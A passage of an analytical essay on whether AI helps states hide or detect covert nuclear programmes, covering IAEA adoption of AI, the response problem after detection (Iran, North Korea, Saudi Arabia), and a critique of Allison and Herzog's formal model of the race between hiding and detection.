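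The United States and China lead in AI and run some of the world's largest intelligence services. These services hold archives of images and intercepted messages that no covert programme can match. For detection, the archives may matter more than a few months' lead in models, because much of the benefit of AI depends on having records to analyse. Each government can also order its own services to adopt a tool without asking any other state. The services publish little about their use of AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has already helped them.

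The advantage is also uneven. An intelligence service watches rivals more closely than friends, and may prefer not to expose an ally. States without such a service depend on the IAEA and on what other states choose to share, so how quickly the IAEA adopts AI matters to most governments.

### What the IAEA had in use by November 2026

The IAEA's largest gains in authority have tended to follow a failure. Inspectors uncovered the scale of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and the agency's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol six years later. Each state still had to decide whether to accept it.

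The agency does adopt new tools without a crisis, but gradually. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, report that it acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, with hardly any growth in the last two of those years. By 2025 the total was about five times the 2017 figure, according to numbers Xinhua reported from the November 2026 safeguards symposium.

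The IAEA has adopted AI in a similar way. It collects public information with a program called the Open-Source Information System, which searches the web continuously and passes documents to analysts for review. Parada and colleagues describe earlier prototypes that used machine learning to predict which documents would be relevant and to sort them by stage of nuclear fuel production. According to the IAEA, AI was already helping to select open-source information and review surveillance footage by the time of the agency's January 2025 workshop. A year later, most other uses were still plans or requests for support.

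| Task | Position at the IAEA | Use against a hidden plant |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out relevant public information | In use by January 2025 | Direct, if the programme leaves public traces |
| Reviewing surveillance footage | In use by January 2025 | Indirect, by freeing inspectors' time |
| Wider AI and analysis tools for verification | A top priority for outside support in January 2026 | Direct, if they combine evidence from several sources |
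| Processing radar and thermal satellite data | A top priority for outside support in January 2026 | Mostly for reactors and construction |
| Real-time detection of highly enriched uranium at declared plants | Seeking outside support in January 2026 | None, since it covers declared plants |
| Recommending a conclusion about a state | Left to people | None |

In January 2026 the IAEA also announced SGAi, an initiative to identify uses for AI in safeguards, deploy it and set rules for it. A companion project, SGLake, is meant to combine scattered safeguards data on one secure platform. Four of the agency's 17 highest priorities for outside support concern advanced analysis, the data it needs or the staff's ability to use it. The agency still needs to join up its records and train its staff, so it is at an early stage of adopting AI, regardless of how good the models it could buy are.

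The symposium in November 2026 was the agency's first since 2022. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026) lists sessions on deploying AI and on overseeing AI tools over their working lives. It also names AI and 3D printing as technologies that could undermine safeguards. Xinhua reported that at the opening Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, singled out progress since 2022 in working with industry, training national authorities and developing inspectors' equipment. AI was not among the achievements Xinhua reported, which is consistent with the agency having a few working tools but no large deployment.

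The agency has good reasons for some of this slowness. It handles governments' secrets and keeps part of its work on a network cut off from the internet, so analysts cannot paste those documents into a commercial chatbot. It must also defend its findings to states that may dispute them. Participants in the 2025 workshop advised it to begin with small trials instead of waiting for perfect tools, and to consider simple models that do one task well. They also recommended retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up passages in a chosen library and then cites them in its answer. Staff can update the library without retraining the model and can check each answer against its source.

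Open-weight models could make this easier, because inspectors could run a strong model inside the agency's own network without handing confidential records to a company. Running a model privately also lets a covert programme avoid the developer's oversight.

Europe shows that adoption can go faster. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a tool that picks out surveillance footage in which something relevant may have happened. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cut the events needing close manual review from 700 to 11 in one six-month period. The Centre, which built the tool for Euratom, says the tool still catches everything that matters but gives no figure for missed events. Inspectors trained the models themselves and then tested them at length, which probably helped them trust the results. The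 tool monitors declared sites, so it would help find a hidden plant only if Euratom or the IAEA used the saved time to look elsewhere.

### Money for new tools

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* lists a total regular budget of €442.1 million for the IAEA, which has to cover nuclear safety, science and development as well as safeguards. Within safeguards, the IAEA pays for core work such as inspections from the regular budget and relies heavily on voluntary contributions to develop new abilities. AI tools therefore depend largely on voluntary contributions, which are less predictable. According to the IAEA, voluntary payments to the whole agency fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4 per cent, in 2024, while members' mandatory dues rose by 2 per cent.

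Donors can also give staff, equipment or research. The United States, China and Russia all run support programmes for safeguards, so the United States and China, which have the strongest AI, can directly improve the inspectors' tools. The agency is asking donors for steadier commitments and exploring a fund that would accept money, services and equipment from companies. An AI developer could provide computing power or engineers through the fund. Governments under investigation might question whether a tool built by an American or Chinese company was biased against them, so the agency would need to test donated tools itself.

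A long gap between a detection tool's successful trial and its routine use would matter more if secret production programmes became faster. If a tool that doubles the rate of discovery takes four years to go from prototype to daily use, a five-year programme started when the prototype appears would be exposed to it only in the final year, and a two-year programme would finish before the tool was in use.

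### Rich states, poor states and armed groups

A rich industrial state without nuclear weapons gains the most speed from AI. It can afford the computers to run open-weight models privately, and it has the engineers and factories to use their output. Developers' restrictions would hardly slow it down. It also already has a large ordinary industry, the best-known protection against suspicion. But the IAEA should class its route to a weapon as short and check it more often, and many such states have an Additional Protocol in force. Intelligence services may be the weak point in detection, since a rich state is often an ally of the countries that would be watching it.

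A poor state can download the same model but can do less with it. It may lack the computers to run a large model well, and it probably lacks the precision industry to make what the model describes. It would still have to buy equipment abroad, where analysts have their best chance of noticing the programme, and the work would probably take longer. AI could give it planning and fault-finding skills that Libya never had, which would raise the danger from a low starting point. In the first few years, better detection seems likely to outweigh that help, as long as somebody with good tools is watching the country. Poor states are also the least able to watch their neighbours, and would have to accept another government's word or wait for the IAEA.

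A non-state group has no realistic prospect of running an enrichment plant or a reactor in secret. Case Lackner and Kara think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond such a group. Even for a crude device, it would have to steal the material, and a theft would not give outsiders years to notice. AI developers' restrictions are more useful against such a group than against a state, because a small group is more likely to depend on a public AI service and less able to run its own large model. Open-weight models weaken that protection too, but guards and barriers would still protect the material.

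## What happens after something is found

Even when outsiders find a hidden plant in time, somebody has to act on the discovery. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, "After detection, what?" Governments were then discussing a nuclear test ban, and Iklé thought they were studying how to catch violations while neglecting what would follow. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

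### Detection times response

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the rest of his reasoning. Sanctions might stop a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and the injured country might avoid them to protect policies it cared about more. Iklé therefore doubted that sanctions would work without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures return the injured country to the military position it would have had without the agreement. They deter poorly, because a cheater loses nothing if caught and gains otherwise. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off, but they also cost the injured country money and risk an arms race.

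A formula makes the logic clearer. Let *P* be the detection probability, *q* the chance that other governments respond effectively once they know, *G* the gain from getting away with it and *L* the loss that a response inflicts. The cheater can then expect a gain of

(1 − *Pq*)*G* − *PqL*

With purely restorative measures, the penalty *L* is zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection and response are both certain. Suppose the chance of finding a five-year programme, *P*, is the illustrative 83 per cent, and the chance of a response, *q*, is 50 per cent. The penalty then has to be more than 1.4 times the gain to deter the programme. Perfect detection would reduce that to 1.0 times, whereas a certain response would reduce it to 0.2 times. No government calculates this neatly, but deterrence depends on the product of *P* and *q*, so AI that raises *P* adds little deterrence where *q* is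 close to zero.

Roberts found that by 2001 governments had more ways to respond than Iklé had foreseen, including specialised inspection bodies and a UN Security Council willing to act in some cases. But he noticed that states rarely punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

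### Where the time goes

Several steps usually have to happen before anyone responds to a discovery. The table shows them for one example, the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran.

| Step | How long it took for Natanz | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Several years of partial evidence before August 2002 | Yes, by searching more images and records |
| Shared finding | An opposition group named the site in August 2002 | Partly, where public data can confirm a secret source |
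| Access | 6 months, to the IAEA's visit in February 2003 | Hardly, because the state decides |
| Formal judgement | 31 months, to the IAEA board's finding of non-compliance in September 2005 | A little, by preparing evidence faster |
| Response | 15 months, to the first UN sanctions in December 2006 | Hardly for sanctions, more for military planning |

Sanctions came 52 months after public exposure and 46 months after inspectors first got inside. Lack of evidence explains only part of that delay. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for some of that time, and the board held back during the talks. Faster analysis would not have changed that choice. But a government that chooses force can act within days, and software can help it select targets. AI may therefore speed up a military response much more than a diplomatic one.

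### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, so the visit never took place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In a 12-day campaign, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating.

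The strikes left it unclear what happened to Iran's uranium. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, an Agence France-Presse story from June 2026, gives the IAEA's estimate that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent before the American strikes. That amount contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and enriching it to weapons grade would be a short technical step. Inspectors have not been able to verify any of it since the strikes. They have lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that links today's material to what they last checked.

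A new war began on 28 February 2026. The French agency reported that nuclear facilities had been hit again, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a November Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, says there had been no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. Both reports can be true if the 2026 strikes were smaller.

For a few weeks in the summer, inspections seemed likely to resume. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in June, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expected his inspectors to return, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. The memorandum called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under the agency's supervision. But RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) notes that President Trump said Iran had accepted the highest level of inspection, while Iran said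 it had no plans to allow any. By 10 July, The Irish Times' *Does Trump have a Plan C for Iran?* (2026) was describing the memorandum as a failure.

Even a working agreement would have left inspectors with a difficult measurement. Matthew Sharp, a former White House official, told RFE/RL that inspectors need to measure the uranium before Iran dilutes it. If Iran handed over a tonne of uranium at 5 per cent, it could have made this by mixing about 72 kilograms of the 60 per cent material with natural uranium, or taken the whole tonne from existing low-enriched stock and kept all the 60 per cent material. The enrichment level would be the same either way, so it would not show which Iran had done.

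In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency says it does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Its inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran replied that the United States, as a board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to plan further attacks. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme.

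Iran has an obvious motive to exaggerate this fear, but an attacker would want to know where the uranium is, which is what inspectors would be trying to establish. Iran's conditions for access have also changed. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wanted a new protocol for inspecting damaged sites, according to the state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Abdul Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November he said the agency could not demand access while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. He called the ban a wartime security measure and denied that it had anything to do with secrecy.

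Iklé wanted violators to expect a damaging response, and Iran suffered one. The strikes reduced its capacity to enrich uranium, but they also led to the end of the inspections from which other governments knew how much uranium it had. AI cannot replace those inspections from outside the country.

### What satellites could and could not settle

A diplomatic source told Agence France-Presse in June that the IAEA had seen no movement at Isfahan or Natanz since the war began. That is some evidence that nobody took large loads out of the tunnels in those months, but it does not establish that the uranium was in them. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount was at Isfahan, but he had no inspectors there to confirm it.

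Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex just over a mile from Natanz, raises a different problem. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran says no nuclear work is going on inside, though it has told the IAEA since 2020 that it intends to do some there. The agency has never been able to check, because Iran keeps inspectors out.

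The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, then identified another site, a tunnel complex near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Images from 24 November showed at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and what looked like a store for explosives. The institute could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site resembled Iranian missile bases, but said it was too early to tell.

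The institute traced the first visible work to December 2025, about eleven months before it published. Change-detection software might have flagged the digging within weeks, and intelligence services may have noticed it that early anyway. With earlier notice, analysts would have had more images of the construction, but they would still have had to work out what the tunnels were for.

### North Korea and Saudi Arabia

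Outsiders know about North Korea's enrichment, and production is growing. Grossi told the IAEA board in November 2026 that the country had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. He had previously reported another plant operating at Kangson and a further one under construction at Yongbyon. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, so the agency relies mainly on satellite images.

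For these plants *P* is practically 1, and the problem is *q*. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006, which makes an attack extremely dangerous. Russia and China vetoed new UN sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. AI could improve estimates of how much material the plants make, but poor estimates didn't cause either veto.

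The proposed nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would leave a gap in inspectors' access. According to The Jerusalem Post's description of the inspection text, the IAEA could visit any place on a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors were already there. Saudi Arabia has not signed the Additional Protocol, so the agency would have no matching right to visit an undeclared building. It could request a special inspection under the country's ordinary safeguards agreement, but it has rarely used that power, and North Korea refused such a request in 1993. If AI flagged a suspicious hall outside the covered sites, inspectors might be kept out while governments argued over access.

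The text would help more with a formal judgement. It confines enrichment and reprocessing to covered sites, so a secret plant anywhere else would break the agreement, whatever its purpose. Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory", but he is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least to accept his candidacy. US lawmakers had not yet approved the deal in November. The terms matter partly because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

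### The disclosure dilemma

A government that learns of a secret plant may not want to reveal how it knows. Other governments have no reason to act if it keeps quiet, but publishing the evidence may help the accused state identify the informant or replace tapped phones. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international organisation can ease this dilemma by receiving intelligence in confidence, checking it and acting on it without circulating it. Using data on disclosures to the IAEA, they find that governments shared more once the agency had become better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

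Inspectors also gained new legal powers in the 1990s, so the effect of better secrecy is hard to isolate. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge a political drawback, which is that governments with the most intelligence gain influence over what the agency investigates.

AI could make it easier to disclose a discovery when the same facts exist in public data. An intelligence service that heard of a plant from an informant could have analysts use AI to search commercial images and trade records for it, then publish only what they found there. Other governments might mistake this for an independent discovery, although the informant's report prompted the search. Governments may also want to keep their detection software secret. If a government explains which features revealed a plant, the next state to build one can avoid them.

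### Whether others would believe an AI finding

Iklé wrote that evidence of a violation must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts gives several cases in which American evidence did not. The Reagan administration could not build support for its claim that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons, known as yellow rain, in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 and failed to persuade critics that the factory had any connection with weapons. The false claims about Iraq's weapons, made after Roberts wrote, gave sceptical governments a much stronger reason for doubt.

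How persuasive an AI finding would be depends on whether it leads inspectors to physical evidence or has to serve as the evidence itself. If a program points to a building and inspectors then find enriched uranium in samples wiped from its walls, nobody has to trust the program. A probability with no sample to support it is much weaker evidence, especially because there are too few known cases of hidden plants to test the program on.

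Publishing the original images and records would help, because other governments could then repeat the analysis with their own experts and unrelated models. An accused state might claim that the images were AI-generated, but that claim is easier to refute if several satellite operators hold matching originals. These precautions are more useful with governments that have not made up their minds. Roberts suspects that some governments find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in penalties, and an unexplained score from an American model would be easy to dispute.

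### Earlier warning and mistaken attacks

Early detection can make a response more likely because it gives governments more choices. Before a plant has made any material, they can block a shipment, apply pressure in private, offer the state something in return for stopping, or ask for a visit. Once the material exists, the state can move it, and bombing the plant may not destroy the material. North Korea's history gives this argument some support. Inspectors caught it understating its plutonium work in 1992, and the United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in 1994. The chief US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in securing the freeze. It lasted about eight years, although North Korea secretly pursued enrichment during that time.

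Diplomacy also takes time, and AI may leave less of it. If sanctions always came 52 months after discovery, as they did with Natanz, outsiders would have to find a five-year programme within its first eight months for sanctions to begin before it finished. A one-year programme would always finish before sanctions arrived. Agreeing on the penalty in advance would save some of that time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a participant restore UN sanctions within about 30 days, and no country could veto this. Britain, France and Germany began that process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China rejected the move. More than a year afterwards, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.

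Early evidence is usually more ambiguous too. In 2007 American intelligence agencies were confident that Syria was building a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant to separate the plutonium. President George W. Bush favoured diplomacy and declined to bomb the reactor, but Israel bombed it.

Syria's reactor was real, but a confident finding can be wrong. In the earlier example with a million industrial sites, a site flagged by two independent sources had a 16 per cent chance of being a plant, so a government that bombed such sites would be wrong about five times in six. An official who saw only a model's stated confidence of 95 per cent might not realise this. The less time a programme might need, the more pressure that official would face to act before anyone had checked. Checking does not always stop a government from attacking.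 Inspectors worked in Iraq for almost four months before the 2003 invasion and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

An attack may not depend on new evidence. Cook reports that Trump said on 26 November 2026 that the United States would "definitely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if it resumed large-scale strikes, although he added that it had seen no real activity there recently.

Governments can limit the damage from false alarms by matching each response to how sure they are and how easily they could reverse it. A 1 per cent chance of a hidden plant may justify buying another satellite image, and a 16 per cent chance may justify asking for a visit. Sanctions need much stronger evidence, though governments can lift them if the alarm proves false. Nobody can undo an air strike, so it needs the strongest evidence, preferably including samples from inside the building. When a state refuses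 entry, as Iran and North Korea do, other governments lose their best chance of discovering that an alarm was false.

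## A formal model of the race and what its result depends on

Allison and Herzog represent the contest between hiding and finding in a single mathematical model with two indices. The first covers everything that helps a state build a weapon in secret, including AI, 3D printing and design software. The second covers everything that helps outsiders notice. The model has no separate terms for uranium and plutonium, or for satellites and trade records. The chance of catching a programme depends only on the difference between the two indices, so the assumptions behind each result are fairly easy to find.

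### How the model works

The hiding index, *H*, starts at 20 in 2025 and follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near a ceiling. The ceiling is 120, because even excellent advice cannot remove the physical limits on materials and output. With *t* as the number of years since the start and *g* as the speed of growth,

*H* = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e⁻ᵍᵗ)

Allison and Herzog expect this growth to be smooth because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. They expect detection to improve in jumps because governments have usually paid for better tools only after a crisis. The detection index, *D*, starts at 50 and therefore rises in two steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. They compare these gains to the introduction of swipe samples and of routine sharp satellite images.

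Neither index has a unit. The starting values express a common judgement that detectors are well ahead today. If *x* is the detectors' lead, *D* − *H*, the detection probability *p* is

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁰·⁴ˣ)

Detection is almost certain when detectors are far ahead, 55 per cent when the two sides are level, and close to 10 per cent when detectors are far behind. The 10 per cent is a floor, since some chance of exposure always remains. (Two other versions of the formula in the article have a sign reversed, so that better hiding would make detection more likely. The published results follow the version given here.)

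In Allison and Herzog's model, states begin covert attempts at an average rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They get this figure by giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. As a check, they count the programmes that both began and were discovered between 1991 and 2024. There were two, Iran's and Syria's, which gives a rate of 0.06 a year, excluding any programme that was never discovered.

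The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, *R*, adds up the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of escape at each moment:

*R* = 0.05 × ∫₀¹⁰ (1 − *p*) d*t*

With slow AI progress, for example, the hiding index is 46 and the detection index is 55 in year 5, and outsiders still catch 97 per cent of attempts. In year 7, just after the detection index's second jump, hiding is at 60 and detection at 59, and the probability of detection is 46 per cent. By year 10, hiding has risen to 80 while detection is still at 59, and the probability of detection has fallen to its floor of 10 per cent.

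### The published results

The slow case assumes that AI levels off at about the ability of a good graduate student and that hiding technology doubles every three years, roughly the rate at which 3D printing has spread. The medium case uses a doubling time of 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. The fast case uses seven months, the rate at which some AI abilities were doubling in 2025. Because the ceiling slows growth from the start, the index takes about a third longer to double than these figures.

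Allison and Herzog then add a large early investment in detection, which they call a "moonshot". It raises the detection index by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes the detection probability respond more sharply to the lead (0.6 replaces 0.4 in the formula). In another variation, more states attempt secret production as hiding gets further ahead of detection. The attempt rate rises towards four times its normal level, reaching half of that increase when hiding leads by 40 points.

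| AI progress | Ordinary detection | With early investment | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Early investment, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The figures are expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years (R). The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴿ, or 16, 23 and 33 per cent for the three speeds with ordinary detection. If more states are tempted, the chance in the fast case is 76 per cent, or 59 per cent with the investment. The model has no term for programmes that fail for technical or organisational reasons, as Libya's did, so an undetected attempt does not necessarily produce a bomb.

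### The authors' caveats and advice

A note in the online version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, where readers can change the settings, describes Allison and Herzog's model as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". No data exist for estimating several of the settings, so Allison and Herzog chose values that seemed plausible. They leave out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, although these drive real decisions to seek a bomb. They also treat attempts as independent, although one state's programme may well prompt a rival to start its own.

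The paper's advice depends on how fast AI improves. At slow and medium speeds, the paper favours early spending on detection. It proposes a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative, in which governments, inspectors and technology companies would fund prizes and prototype sensors, and teams would act as a state trying to hide a programme. It also recommends agreements that let technical bodies update inspection methods without renegotiating the whole treaty.

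They conclude that at the fast speed, spending on detection brings much smaller returns than slowing the spread of hiding technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb. They have in mind measures such as security assurances, export controls that cover open-weight models, and limits on the release of model parameters. Herzog's later paper with two colleagues, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), argues that AI companies' decisions about releasing advanced models can directly affect risk.

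Such controls may only cause a delay. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) points out that once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring. A delay still has some value in Allison and Herzog's model, and a simple approximation shows how much.

### A count of years in the lead

The detection formula is so steep that the share of attempts that go undetected rises abruptly, from almost none when detectors have a comfortable lead to 90 per cent when they are well behind. Each year in which hiding is ahead therefore adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts, and other years add almost nothing.

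In the fast case *g* is 1.19, and hiding catches up when *H* reaches 50. That happens at *t* = 1.07 years, the solution of 5e⁻¹·¹⁹ᵗ = 1.4. Hiding stays ahead for the remaining 8.93 years, and 8.93 × 0.045 = 0.40, which matches the published result. The same arithmetic nearly reproduces the published results for the other cases.

| Case | Year in which hiding takes the lead | Years in the lead by year 10 | Years × 0.045 | Published result |
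|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fast | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow, with investment | 10.3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium, with investment | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast, with investment | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The investment does little in the fast case because it delays the crossing by only four months. Its success in the slow case depends partly on the choice of a ten-year period. In that case, hiding overtakes detection about four months after the period ends, and over fifteen years the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.21. Hiding eventually overtakes detection in every scenario because its index approaches 120, while the detection index reaches at most 59, or 82 with the investment. Allison and Herzog's results therefore concern when detectors lose their lead, since the model's assumptions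 ensure that they eventually will.

By the same rule, an AI control that delayed the crossing by two years would prevent about 0.09 undetected attempts in the decade. Unless more states try, the rule also caps the number of undetected attempts at 0.45, the total if hiding took the lead on the first day. The fast case is already close to that cap.

Allison and Herzog write that when growth is steep, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. This holds in the formula's fast case, but the benefit is small. Moving the first ordinary upgrade from year 3 to year 1 delays the crossing by about seven weeks, while doubling it in year 3 has no effect because hiding has already reached 105. In the medium case, the advice is wrong for the same upgrade, since moving it forward changes almost nothing and doubling it delays the crossing by six months.

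The switch is also implausibly abrupt. In the fast case, the detection probability falls from 98 to 12 per cent within seven months, around the end of the first year. Nothing in the evidence on air sampling, trade records or informants suggests that detection could fall so quickly. A reactor would still give off as much heat as before, and states would still be using uranium and equipment they had already bought.

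### Detection today and over a programme's life

The starting lead of 30 points implies that about one attempt in 180,000 escapes detection today. Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the formula to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions, but a lead of only about 5 points would produce that detection rate. Even 90 per cent is too high for hidden plants, since the public record implies about a 43 per cent chance of finding a five-year programme.

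Making the curve flatter, so that today's 30-point lead corresponds to 90 per cent, changes the main results little. The slow case rises from 0.17 to about 0.18 and the fast case stays at about 0.40, because more attempts escape before the crossing and fewer escape soon after it. The flatter curve has a larger effect on the benefit of early investment. If the investment steepens this curve by half, as it does the original, the slow case gives about 0.05 undetected attempts instead of 0.003. The investment would still be worthwhile, but it would no longer remove nearly all the risk.

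A larger omission is that the model checks each attempt only once, against the technology of the time, so the chance of discovery does not accumulate over the years a programme runs. A one-year programme and a ten-year programme that start together face the same odds. If the 10 per cent floor instead applied to each year of a five-year programme, outsiders would find 41 per cent of programmes even when hiding was far ahead of detection, and the fast case would fall from 0.40 to about 0.26. If AI also shortened programmes, some of that improvement in detection would disappear.

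Checking programmes throughout their lives could also make the results worse. In the model's fast case, a state that starts work six months before the crossing is almost certain to be caught, even though it would do most of the work after detectors had fallen behind. Whether such checking raises or lowers the total depends on how long programmes take and when they start.

### Errors in the sensitivity tests

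Allison and Herzog tested which settings matter most, but some of their conclusions do not follow from their formulas. They write that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fast case. Under the formula, once hiding is far ahead, this change reduces the share of attempts that escape detection from 90 to 85 per cent, which cuts the risk by about 6 per cent. Halving the risk would take a floor of 55 per cent. They also write in their appendix that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by roughly a quarter, which does fit the formula.

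The correction matters for policy because the paper recommends raising the floor, for example through wider environmental sampling, as one of the two most effective measures. This may still be good advice, but the floor would have to rise by much more than 5 percentage points to have the effect the paper describes.

The paper's other leading measure is to reduce the temptation for more states to try. It reports that raising the maximum boost to the attempt rate from one to five times the normal rate more than doubles the risk at every speed of AI progress. Its table contradicts this for slow progress, where the boost makes no difference to the risk. Since the risk rises in proportion to the boost, the published results for medium-speed progress imply an increase of about 45 per cent, and the risk more than doubles only when progress is fast.

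The published figures for temptation in the fast case are also slightly off. The printed formula gives about 1.34 undetected attempts, not 1.44, and about 0.92 with the investment, not 0.90. The investment would then cut the risk by 31 per cent, not the 37.5 per cent that Allison and Herzog report. Temptation remains the most dangerous element of the model and the least well founded. Allison and Herzog assume that two or three more states might start programmes if hiding became much easier, but no past case shows how governments behave when detection has failed so badly, or how they would know that it had.

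### If detection grows like AI

The results depend most on the assumption that hiding improves along a smooth curve while detection improves in a few fixed jumps. The jumps are the same whether AI doubles every three years or every seven months, so faster AI progress gives detectors no extra help. This assumption is hard to defend for software. The models that Mondal and colleagues used to recognise industrial plants in satellite images were general-purpose products, which companies had improved for the same commercial reasons that Allison and Herzog give for improvements in hiding technology.

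Detection can be put on the same S-curve by keeping its starting value of 50 and giving it the same ceiling and speed as hiding:

*D* = 120 ÷ (1 + 1.4e⁻ᵍᵗ)

The slow and medium cases then produce almost no undetected attempts in ten years, and the figure for the fast case falls from 0.40 to about 0.13. The detectors' lead first widens to about 37 points because they start on a steeper part of the curve. It then shrinks to almost nothing as both sides approach the ceiling, which leaves a detection probability of 55 per cent. All the remaining risk comes from those later years.

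The result is very sensitive to the detectors' ceiling and to any delay before they start to benefit from AI.

| Detection in the fast case | Expected undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|
| Published jumps | 0.40 |
| Same curve, same ceiling of 120 | 0.13 |
| Same curve, ceiling of 130 | Less than 0.01 |
| Same curve, ceiling of 110 | About 0.30 |
| Same curve and ceiling, but no improvement for the first two years | About 0.30 |

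A 10-point difference between the two ceilings thus determines whether outsiders eventually catch 98 per cent of attempts or 12 per cent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argues, in more general terms, that near a performance ceiling the leader can no longer rely on having better AI, so the outcome depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence. For secret production, this depends on what perfect analysis could find. It could reveal little from an image of a plain roof, but a good deal from a shipment to a company that has no use for the goods.

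Allison and Herzog reasonably reply that agencies adopt new tools slowly even when companies have already built them. On the shared curve, detection starts 30 points ahead, and hiding takes 5.5 years to catch up in the slow case, 3.9 in the medium case and 1.1 in the fast case. If detection begins to improve later than that, hiding overtakes it and stays ahead until both reach the ceiling. The IAEA could probably adopt AI in time in the slow case. Its record makes it doubtful that it could do so in the fast case, although the largest intelligence services might.

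In Allison and Herzog's model, slower AI growth holds back only the hiding side, so restricting AI can only help detection. If both sides use the same models, a general slowdown holds back detectors too. It would still give agencies more time to adopt existing tools, which is valuable if their main problem is delay.

### When the gains cancel out

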